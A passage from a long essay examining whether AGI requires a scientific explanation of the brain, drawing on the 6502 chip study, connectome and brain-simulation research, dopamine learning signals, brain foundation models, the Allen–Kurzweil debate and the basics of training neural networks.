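Some neuroscientists replied that a chip is a poor model of a brain. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that part of the audience at an early presentation accused the researchers of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that many programs can run on one chip without changing it, while a brain rewires itself whenever it learns, so its software is its hardware. Brains also have spare circuits that take over when others fail. Evolution specialized brains over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

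Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be cautious about generalizing from chips to brains, but noted that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It has only a few thousand parts, none of them behaves randomly, and a researcher can measure them all. Brains also have modules, and rhythms that may serve as clocks, so they saw little reason to think the same methods would be more revealing when used on brains.

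Their answer is good for most of the methods but weaker for lesions. A chip that can run any program reuses the same adder for everything, so deleting transistors is bound to mislead. Mammalian brains are far more specialized, as Jonas and Kording concede, and damage to particular areas reliably takes away certain abilities, such as speech. But a lesion mainly shows where something happens. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that researchers can assign functions to brain areas, but "we don't actually understand how the brain computes".

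### Understanding how a network learns

An engineer can explain the 6502 briefly because people designed it in layers, but the brain may have no explanation that short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) examined this problem in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* using artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, its makers can inspect every one of its millions of weights and still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

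Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this is because some skills can't be reduced to a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, though people have written instruction books for centuries. Researchers trying to shrink networks that recognize everyday objects have had trouble getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to make sense of. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, none of which they could have worked out from a principle.

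The network's architecture (how its units connect), its objective (the score that training tries to improve) and its learning rule (how the weights change in response to examples) can be described compactly. Lillicrap and Kording propose that neuroscientists look for the same three things in the brain by studying its anatomy, its objectives and how its connections change, and that they ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. The size of the genome gives some reason for optimism. It holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the figure Moravec used, the genome is more than 16,000 times too small to store even one bit about each. Genes therefore can't specify each connection separately, and whatever they contribute must be much more compact than the finished brain.

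It is debatable whether knowing the recipe amounts to understanding the result. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that captures the structure of a subject and helps a person predict and compress facts about it. The recipe for a Go network is compact, but nobody can use it to predict the network's next move without training and running the network, so by this definition it gives at best a partial understanding of what the trained network does. The recipe does let people build the network, and build a different one for another task, which a list of weights would not. Lillicrap and Kording count this as understanding, and it is probably the most useful kind for someone who wants to build a mind.

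They leave open the possibility that the brain can be explained. It may be more modular than an artificial network, or its noise may keep it simple, and someone may yet find a compact way to describe trained networks.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are more hopeful. They argue that a few biological facts, such as that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy, greatly narrow down the procedures a brain could be using. Suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, such as an animal's speed and the time of day. Given those two facts, the arrangement that uses the least energy is often to give each quantity its own neuron, and a researcher can then learn something about the procedure by recording single cells. Models built on such facts reproduce the behavior of some real neurons, including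 cells that help animals keep track of where they are. But Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and that scientists studying vision don't know the procedure the brain uses or, often, even the task it is performing.

### A working copy that nobody can explain

Suppose a laboratory scans one person's brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. The copy talks, learns new skills, does the person's job and passes every test the person would pass. The staff know how each simulated neuron responds to its inputs and can look at any neuron at any moment, but nobody can explain how the copy reasons.

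The staff have built a copy that does what the brain does. They can predict the person's responses by trying each situation on the copy first, at least as far as random events in the brain allow, and they can find a picture that will produce a chosen response by testing thousands of pictures on it. But they still can't explain the procedure the copy follows. Serre and Pavlick make this point about simulators that no test can distinguish from a real brain. Passing such a test shows that the simulator predicts well but doesn't explain how it works, so scientists may have replaced one system they don't understand with another.

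Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of how such a copy might be made, argue that the builders would need detailed data about the brain's parts and knowledge of how those parts behave, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. The simulated 6502 is a small working example, since it was made from photographs and a wiring diagram. But the simulation's makers knew exactly what a transistor does. Neurons are far more complicated, and the builders of a brain copy would have to know which properties of neurons matter. If they left out an important one, the copy might fail, and they would have trouble finding out why without an explanation of how the whole brain works.

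If the copy worked, it would be AGI by the usual definitions, even if its builders could not explain how the brain works. The design premise is therefore false in principle if it requires an explanation of the whole brain. If it requires only whatever knowledge engineers need to build AGI, it is true but trivial. A critic has to argue that in practice nobody will be able to build AGI without first having an explanation of the brain. That is a claim about engineering as much as about the brain, and the gaps in neuroscience are not enough to establish it.

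The measurement premise requires only a bound on the computation. The laboratory could measure how many FLOP/s the copy uses, and that amount would be enough for AGI. But AGI would already exist by then, and a forecaster needs a bound beforehand. The 6502 shows how to get one and how loose it can be.

The chip's clock in the Atari console ticked about 1.19 million times a second. Someone who knew only this and the number of transistors could assume that each transistor switches on at most once per tick, and multiply to get an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁹ switching events per second. A programmer gets a few hundred thousand instructions per second out of the chip. As an estimate of the computing needed to do what the chip does for its programs, the limit is therefore too high by a factor of roughly 10,000. An error of that size shifts the forecast date for reaching a computing threshold by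 about 23 years if computing grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and by four years if it grows tenfold a year.

Copying a system without using an explanation of it can also waste computing. The simulator that Jonas and Kording used ran at about 1,000 clock ticks per second, more than a thousand times slower than the original 1970s chip. Programmers who knew what each of the chip's instructions does had already written emulators that ran Atari games at full speed on 1990s home computers. This supports Yudkowsky's point that how much computing a builder needs depends on what the builder knows.

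To set an upper limit on how much computing the brain does, a forecaster also has to know which physical events to count. For a chip, the events are transistors switching. The obvious choice for the brain is the signals that pass between neurons, but if chemical reactions inside each cell also do part of the computing, a limit based on those signals will be too low.

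## How much neuroscience understands in 2026

The first premise of the objection is that neuroscience can explain little of how the brain produces intelligence. Neuroscientists have good explanations of some things nervous systems do, and these show what an explanation of intelligence would have to provide.

### What neuroscientists can explain

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the cell's membrane open and positively charged sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. About a millisecond later the sodium channels close, potassium ions flow out through other channels, and the voltage drops back. The spike travels along the neuron's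 output fiber to its synapses, where it releases chemicals that push the next neurons toward or away from their own thresholds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process in equations, after experiments on the giant nerve fiber of the squid. They calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 meters per second, and measured 21.2.

People who simulate many neurons at once usually use a simpler model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

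τ × dV/dt = V_rest − V + R × I

V is the cell's voltage, I is the incoming current, and R is the cell's resistance. Without input, the voltage leaks back toward its resting value at a speed set by τ. When V reaches the threshold, the model neuron fires and V resets. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes that most simulations of wiring maps start from this model, although real neurons have dozens of kinds of ion channels.

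Neuroscientists can also explain part of how animals learn from rewards. A small group of neurons in the midbrain releases dopamine over large parts of the brain, and their firing closely follows a quantity from a learning algorithm, the reward prediction error:

prediction error = reward received now + reward expected from now on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a light comes on, and two seconds later a monkey gets a squirt of juice worth one unit. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the light causes no prediction error and the juice causes an error of +1. The monkey gradually learns from these errors that the light means juice. After many trials, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, which is an error of +1, and the juice causes no error because the monkey expects it. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons fire faster than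 usual when the error is positive, at their usual rate when it is zero, and more slowly when it is negative. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from psychologists' experiments to mathematical models, and then to an algorithm for teaching machines. Researchers found only afterwards that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way.

Newer experiments have complicated this account. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, trained rats to associate cues that had no value to them and found that dopamine also tracked errors in predicting those cues. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions. Cone, Clopath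 and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, point out that some experiments contradict the standard algorithm and propose a replacement. But researchers on both sides of these disputes can write down what they think the neurons compute and test it.

The fruit fly's compass is an even better example. A fly can keep track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. Decades ago, theorists proposed that a brain could do this with a ring of neurons, each representing a direction. Neighbors in the ring excite each other, while activity in one place suppresses activity elsewhere, so only one "bump" of activity survives. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* explains that the position of the bump represents the heading. When the animal turns, other neurons push the bump around the ring by a matching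 amount.

Researchers then found this circuit in the fly. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the fly's "compass" neurons have the wiring and activity that the theory requires. The bump follows the fly's turns and stays in place when the fly stops. So neuroscientists know what this circuit computes, what procedure it uses, and which cells carry it out.

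### Learning, language and reasoning

Whittington and Dorrell observe that many of neuroscience's successes concern simple, well-defined procedures. Keeping track of which way one is facing, for instance, takes little more than adding up turns. No one can describe nearly as precisely how the brain recognizes a scene or understands a sentence.

Neuroscientists know roughly which regions people need for language, partly from patients with damage there. They do not agree on how neurons represent who bit whom in "the dog bit the man", which has the same words as "the man bit the dog". Planning and reasoning pose the same problem on a larger scale, because people can combine familiar ideas in ways nobody has before and then work out what follows. There are many theories of how the brain does this, but none specifies both the procedure and the cells that carry it out, as the theory of the fly's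 compass does.

Neuroscientists also have no agreed account of how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns. Experiments have shown that synapses strengthen or weaken depending on when the neurons on either side fire. But a skill such as reading depends on very many synapses, and when a reader makes a mistake, some process has to determine which ones to change. Engineers solve this problem in artificial networks with backpropagation. The computer works backward through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how a small change in the strength of each connection would affect the error.

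A synapse has much less information. It can respond to the two neurons it joins and to chemicals that reach it, but it has no obvious access to the strengths of connections further along. Whittington and Dorrell therefore consider exact backpropagation implausible in the brain. Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a network whose connections use only local information can approximate backpropagation, but the cortex may not use the same method. Dopamine doesn't settle the question either. If it delivers roughly the same signal to a great many synapses, it can signal that things went better than expected but not which synapses contributed to the result.

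This gap matters for the argument about AGI because the learning rule is one of the things an engineer would most like to copy, and Lillicrap and Kording thought it might be one of the few things about the brain that people could state compactly. The gap also limits what we can learn about people from flies. Mineault notes that wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines what a fly's circuits do, whereas learning determines much of what circuits in the mammalian cortex do.

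### Maps of small brains

Many neuroscientists hoped that a complete wiring map, or connectome, would reveal how a brain works. Jain and Lichtman (2026) still call the connectome the "foundational blueprint of brain function". Neuroscientists have tested this hope longest on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In the 1970s Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began slicing worms and photographing the slices through an electron microscope. They traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs, combined several worms into one map, and published it, nearly complete, in 1986. It had 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*.

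In 2021 researchers published a way to color-code the worm's neurons so they could identify each one while recording the activity of many. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that they found no correlation between the recordings and the map. An independent team got the same result the next year. One possible reason is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing small molecules (neuropeptides) that drift to cells some distance away. A 2023 map of these "wireless" links showed that the average worm neuron has more of them than synaptic ones.

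Both comparisons used neurons that were active on their own. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton instead stimulated neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering about two-thirds of all possible pairs in 113 genetically identical worms. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other. But a model based on the connectome could not reproduce how signals spread, and stimulating a neuron often activated cells that had no anatomical connection to it. Some of these responses shrank in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally.

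The group later got a better result by training a model on part of the data and allowing signals to travel only along the mapped connections. This model predicted many of the remaining responses, including those between neurons with no direct link, and it did poorly when the researchers scrambled the map. So the wiring matters, but the researchers had to measure activity to find out how. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who did not take part, remarked that the origin of the causal links remains hidden inside the model.

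No one has built a complete working copy of the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts. OpenWorm, which volunteers and scientists started in 2011, combines the connectome with models of ion channels and a simulated body. It can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or follow smells and temperatures as a worm does. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to guess the rest from other species. BAAIWorm, a newer model, responds to simple sensory input and moves in a realistic zigzag.

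Researchers have made more progress with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons. Computers traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version of the complete map. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the map into a simulation with few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Another program's prediction of the transmitter determined whether the connection was exciting or inhibiting. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, neurons that help extend the fly's proboscis became active too. Silencing those neurons in living flies stopped the proboscis from extending.

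The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes how Srinivas Turaga and his colleagues built 50 models from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained them to process visual input as a fly does. The models' activity in the motion-detecting pathway agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Such predictions are less reliable elsewhere in the visual system. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford found that connectome models often predict whether a cell prefers light or dark spots but can get finer details wrong, and that cells with partly similar wiring do not necessarily respond alike. The wiring maps also leave out electrical synapses, and because each map shows a single moment, it doesn't show how connections change with experience.

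The table shows how far this work had got by late 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several worms | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 in the brain | Complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
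| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | Small samples, in patients |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. They expect recording to lag behind, because researchers can map a dead brain at any pace but must record a living one while it works. They therefore want to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure, and then apply the method to mammals. They say no one can yet make that inference reliably.

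### The Human Brain Project

Researchers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. Because there is no human connectome, these simulations are mainly tests of whether computers can handle that many simplified neurons. The most ambitious plan for more detailed simulations was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a ten-year budget of about a billion euros. Its leader, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate rodent brains and eventually the human brain. In 2009, he had told a TED audience that if his earlier Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send a hologram of a simulated brain to speak to them in ten years.

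*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews a 2014 book of essays on where neuroscience was heading and discusses what became of the project. Markram lost the leadership in 2015 after a revolt by other neuroscientists, and the project turned partly to building databases and software. Reviewers of one of its recent simulation papers called the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could have produced them. Mineault blames both the project's management, which had to coordinate more than 100 institutions, and its scientific plan. The simulations needed details from inside cells that nobody had measured and that the project never intended to measure. Matteo Carandini had warned in the 2014 book that adding such details to a huge circuit was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes.

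Other plans in the book succeeded. The Allen Institute in Seattle promised catalogs of the brain's cell types, their connections and their responses to images, and delivered them. Mineault concludes that a detailed plan can usually reach its goals if it has a budget and an organization to carry it out.

This record bears on whether progress in understanding the brain follows a trend anyone can extrapolate. Defenders of the objection must claim that it does not. The projects that met their goals were collecting data, and a manager can estimate how many cells a team will map in a year, but it is much harder to predict when someone will explain how the brain works. The book's own forecasts show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its afterword, written as a report by a time traveler from 2064, predicted that the field would lose public support in the 2020s because of disappointing simulations,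 but the backlash against the Human Brain Project came within about a year of the book's publication.

### Models that predict brain activity

Neuroscientists have recently tried collecting a lot of brain data and training artificial networks to predict it. They call these large models foundation models because each can be adapted to many tasks, like the models behind chatbots.

One of the largest came from MICrONS, the project that mapped the cubic millimeter of mouse brain listed in the table. The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The mice were watching action movies, according to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. In April 2025 the researchers published a network with a large core shared by all the mice and a small part fitted to each neuron. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports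 that the network, trained only on natural videos, also predicted responses to still images and noise patterns. With the shared core, the researchers could model a new mouse from little data, and more accurately than with a core trained on that mouse alone. They could also use the numbers that describe each neuron's responses to predict anatomical features that were not in the model's training data.

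Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts activity across the human brain. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in the brain's blood (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). Existing video, audio and language models feed their output into a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and the transformer predicts the fMRI signal (The Goan, *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*). Its predictions were several times as accurate as those of standard linear models. Meta calls the model a "digital twin" of human neural activity and says it works for people, languages and tasks that were not in its training data (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026). But fMRI is slow, and each point it measures combines the activity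 of a very large number of neurons, so even a perfect prediction of the signal would not show what the individual neurons were doing.

### Whether prediction can become explanation

Serre and Pavlick grant that the mouse model captures some facts about anatomy, but say it does not reveal the circuits by which the cortex computes. Their other example is Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts better than older psychological models, but critics found that it sometimes does well even without a description of the task, by using patterns in the person's earlier choices. In those cases, it cannot be predicting choices by reproducing how the person thought about the task.

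Others think the success of these models is already informative. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that a model trained on some animals could not predict neural activity in other animals unless their neurons shared patterns, much as a chatbot relies on the grammar that different writers share. The essay expresses more doubt about whether people will be able to understand what the models have learned. It cites Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire, which nobody found useful.

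In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Brunton of the University of Washington. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that the models will keep improving with more data. In his August review Mineault credited AI with much of the improvement in atlases, tools and models of the brain.

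Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) had already given a reason for caution in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body, fed the worm's neurons sensory information from the fly's body, and trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically because the trained network was flexible enough to make use of almost any input. Since worms have no legs, the simulation cannot show how either animal moves, and Brunton and her colleagues call it biologically meaningless.

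Mineault also recognizes this danger. In September 2026, after the release of a new map of the male fly's nervous system, people posted videos of the "fly brain" playing the video game Beat Saber and controlling robots. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most did not run the full path from the senses through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber program had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

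The sphinx shows that realistic behavior is weak evidence of a correct model, but predictive models can still help researchers find explanations. They are better used to suggest an experiment or a pattern that researchers then check against real cells. Bashivan's group had designed images for particular neurons in monkeys. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* did so in mice, but to find out how much an image could change without changing a neuron's response. The study then applied the MICrONS foundation model to the wiring data and found that neurons that receive a signal tend to tolerate more change than the neurons that send it. Other laboratories can test this finding about how the circuit is organized, though it is far from explaining how a mouse recognizes anything.

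### AI models as accounts of human thought

Some researchers now hope that AI will help explain the human mind even without brain data. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argues that large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, have come to use some of the same principles of thinking as people. He gave his evidence on Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape. People remember the first and last words of a list better than the middle ones, and so do language models. Both have trouble with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the last word forces a reader to start again. Models that can process images, like people, easily find a green L among red Ls, but have more trouble when green Ts are added. Psychologists know something about the mechanisms behind these effects in people, and Sripada infers that similar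 mechanisms operate in the models.

Carroll had been struck by mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Sripada replied that language models receive text in chunks rather than letters, so this error reflects how they take in text more than how they think. He agreed that comparing lists of similar and different behaviors will not settle the question, and that researchers have to look inside the models. In one such study, Anthropic's researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet had represented the final word, "rabbit", before it wrote the words leading up to it. The model was planning ahead, although it produces only one word at a time.

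The behavioral evidence is weaker than Sripada suggests. Any system that reads from left to right and commits to an interpretation early will stumble over the sentence about the horse, whatever it is made of, so the similarity may reflect the task rather than the machinery. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up some human habits without the mechanisms that produced them. Serre and Pavlick have a broader doubt, which is that evolution and childhood development shaped the brain along a particular path, and training a larger model on more data does not reproduce that path. Mariya Toneva, who aligns language models with recordings of brain activity, says in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that AI systems were not built to explain the brain. She would use them as biologists use laboratory animals, by altering them and seeing what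 changes.

Serre and Pavlick also describe an experiment that such work makes possible. Researchers can add a fixed pattern to a language model's internal activity to make it respond to "good" with its opposite, "bad", or with its Spanish translation, "bueno". Each pattern also works for other words. If human brains organize concepts in a similar way, researchers should be able to find such patterns in recordings of people's neural activity. A positive result would be evidence for Sripada's view because it would show a similarity in procedure as well as behavior.

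In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) also hopes that AI may lead to a mechanistic explanation of the mind, but does not expect the explanation to be simple. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, seemed clever until people learned that it mostly repeated their own words back to them. By contrast, Neuroskeptic says, researchers who look inside modern models find as much complexity as the models' behavior suggests. If the human mind is also as complex as its behavior suggests, Lillicrap and Kording were right to doubt that it has a short explanation.

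### How far the premise is true

The premise is true if "account" means an explanation of how people understand language, plan, reason or learn new skills. The most complete theories cover a single cell, one kind of learning signal and a few circuits with simple functions. Jonas and Kording's experiments on a microprocessor suggested that more data alone would not produce such an explanation. Research on the worm supports this, because scientists mapped nearly all of its neurons four decades ago and still disagree about how the map relates to the worm's activity.

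Neuroscientists understand some parts of the visual system in the sense that they can predict much of the activity there, and sometimes control it. These abilities are improving quickly. But activity in the visual cortex is not intelligence. The closest thing to a prediction of human thought is a model like Centaur, which predicts choices in psychology experiments, though its predictions are sometimes right for the wrong reasons. So even if understanding only means being able to predict, neuroscientists still understand little about most of what people mean by intelligence.

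Neuroscientists nevertheless know a lot about the brain's physical parts. They can count neurons and synapses, measure how often cells fire, and describe what happens when they do. But they cannot say which of these details matter, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question for anyone who wants to copy a brain. Whittington and Dorrell would bet that ion channels, branching input fibers, the exact timing of spikes and the cells that support neurons seldom affect which procedure the brain uses, though they admit there are exceptions. If they are right, someone estimating the brain's computing power can leave out most of the chemistry.

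## Whether building AGI requires a theory of the brain

Neuroscientists cannot explain how people reason or learn new skills, but this delays AGI only if engineers need that explanation to build it. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves (MIT Technology Review, October 2011), makes the best-known case that they do. Allen was funding some of the research he described as slow through the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which he founded in 2003.

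### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. Engineers could get the software from a detailed scientific theory of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or by inventing something equivalent from scratch.
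3. The theory is unlikely to arrive by 2045, because neuroscience advances irregularly and shows no sign of the huge acceleration it would need.
4. A copy is unlikely by then too. Even a good scan would leave out how the brain's parts behave, and knowledge of that is not growing exponentially.
5. Invention from scratch is also unlikely, because AI research is far from its goal and is not speeding up enough.

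The last three steps rely on what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake", the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

A year earlier, the neurologist Steven Novella had used illustrative numbers to make a similar point in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). If each further 1 percent of progress is ten times as hard as the one before, and researchers' tools double in power every year, each step takes about 3.3 years, because 3.3 doublings make a factor of ten. Progress is then only steady, even though the tools improve exponentially, and fifty more steps take about 166 years.

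Nobody has measured how fast the difficulty of understanding the brain grows. AI Impacts similarly criticized Allen and Greaves for describing the pace of progress only in words. Without such a measurement, we can't conclude from slow progress and the amount left to learn that a theory of the brain won't be ready by a particular date.

Cannon (2011) soon replied to step 4 in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. People can simulate a whole system without understanding it, but they must understand its parts, as Allen and Greaves had said. The roundworm supports their point because its wiring map is four decades old and nobody has a complete working simulation of it.

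Step 5 matters most for the design premise, because an independent invention would need no theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves seem to have doubted that independent invention was a separate route. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that nobody can create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". This is the design premise if "cognition" means the way human brains think, but if it means thinking in general, computer scientists might work it out without studying a brain.

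Their evidence was the record of AI up to 2011, whose programs they described as brittle. A chess program could not apply its skill to other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a law of physics and could stop holding. Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). In the parts of the exchange reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he compared technology to a gas, whose overall behavior is highly predictable even though nobody can predict where one particle will go.

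Kurzweil's comparison with a gas works if progress is the sum of many small, independent contributions. When N such events are expected, the actual number typically differs from N by a fraction of about 1/√N. This fraction is negligible for the particles in a gas but 45 percent for five breakthroughs, the number McCarthy had in mind when he asked for two Newtons and three Einsteins. The comparison suits cheaper chips fairly well, because they come from the work of many thousands of engineers. It may suit a theory of cognition less well, because such a theory might depend on a handful of ideas.

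Kurzweil's other argument was that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million (*Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, from 2006, had given a range of 30 to 100 million). He assigned half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which is equivalent to about a million lines of code. That is far too little to specify each synapse, so Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat a few designs many times. His example was a small circuit in the cerebellum that occurs about ten billion times.

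The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this argument in August 2010, after Kurzweil used it in a talk. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers replied that the genome is only data and that the program is the development of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a small protein found in the brain, which he said Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does by experimenting on it together with the proteins it acts on, and could not have deduced this from its sequence. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared the genome to a processor. The number of transistors in an Intel chip does not set a limit on the complexity of the software that people will run on it, and a perfect emulator of the chip does not include a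 video game to run on it.

Novella sided mostly with Myers. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. Novella answered that no brain exists without that interaction. The visual cortex, for instance, needs visual input to organize itself.

Kurzweil was right that, apart from the organism's experience, the recipe for a brain is short. But a short recipe may be very hard to carry out. Anyone starting from the genome would have to simulate development molecule by molecule. Kurzweil instead wanted to study the brain itself and borrow methods from it.

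A short recipe can also be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would work is not enough to estimate how long the search will take. So the genome argument weakens the claim that the brain is too complicated for anyone to build its equal, but it can't be used to forecast when someone will.

Myers's comparison with software also looks different now. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, released in 2022, defines a small language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more, not counting the general software libraries it uses. Almost all the information in the trained model comes from the text it trains on, so although the software has to come from somewhere, as Myers said, nobody has to write it. Kurzweil came close to this point in 2011, when he granted that experience adds a lot of information to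 a brain and said the same is true of AI systems.

### Evolution and flight

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of how it works, so such a theory is not strictly necessary for producing intelligence. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and acted on enormous numbers of animals, and engineers who searched as blindly might need more computing power than they will ever have.

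Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described another limit in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that evolution usually produces intelligence. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because their problem-solving ability evolved on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, and humans would be here to ask the question even if it had not.

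The other familiar counterexample is the airplane, which flies without flapping. Allen and Greaves had used birds to argue the opposite, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because one also has to know how the parts work together. They were right about simulating a bird, but the builders of airplanes had an easier task because they only needed a machine that flew.

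The Wright brothers did use some theory, though. After their 1901 glider disappointed them, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They found that the standard figure for air pressure on a surface, which engineers had used for more than a century, was about 50 percent too high. Wilbur had also noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, so the brothers built wings that twisted.

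The inventors of the airplane needed measurements of lift and one or two hints from biology, but they didn't need to know how birds fly. This analogy supports the view that AGI could be built without a theory of the brain. It leaves open whether AGI could also be built without a scientific understanding of AI systems, which has lagged well behind the systems themselves.

### Training instead of designing

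The strongest evidence against the design premise comes from deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. The developers choose a network, a large set of examples and a measure of error. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its error is

error = −log(probability given to the word that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right word a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. The computer then uses backpropagation to adjust every weight:

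new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

A language model is trained by repeatedly adjusting its weights over an enormous amount of text. Nobody programs in what a verb is or how to follow an argument. The developers understand the procedure for changing the weights, but they do not choose what the weights end up doing.

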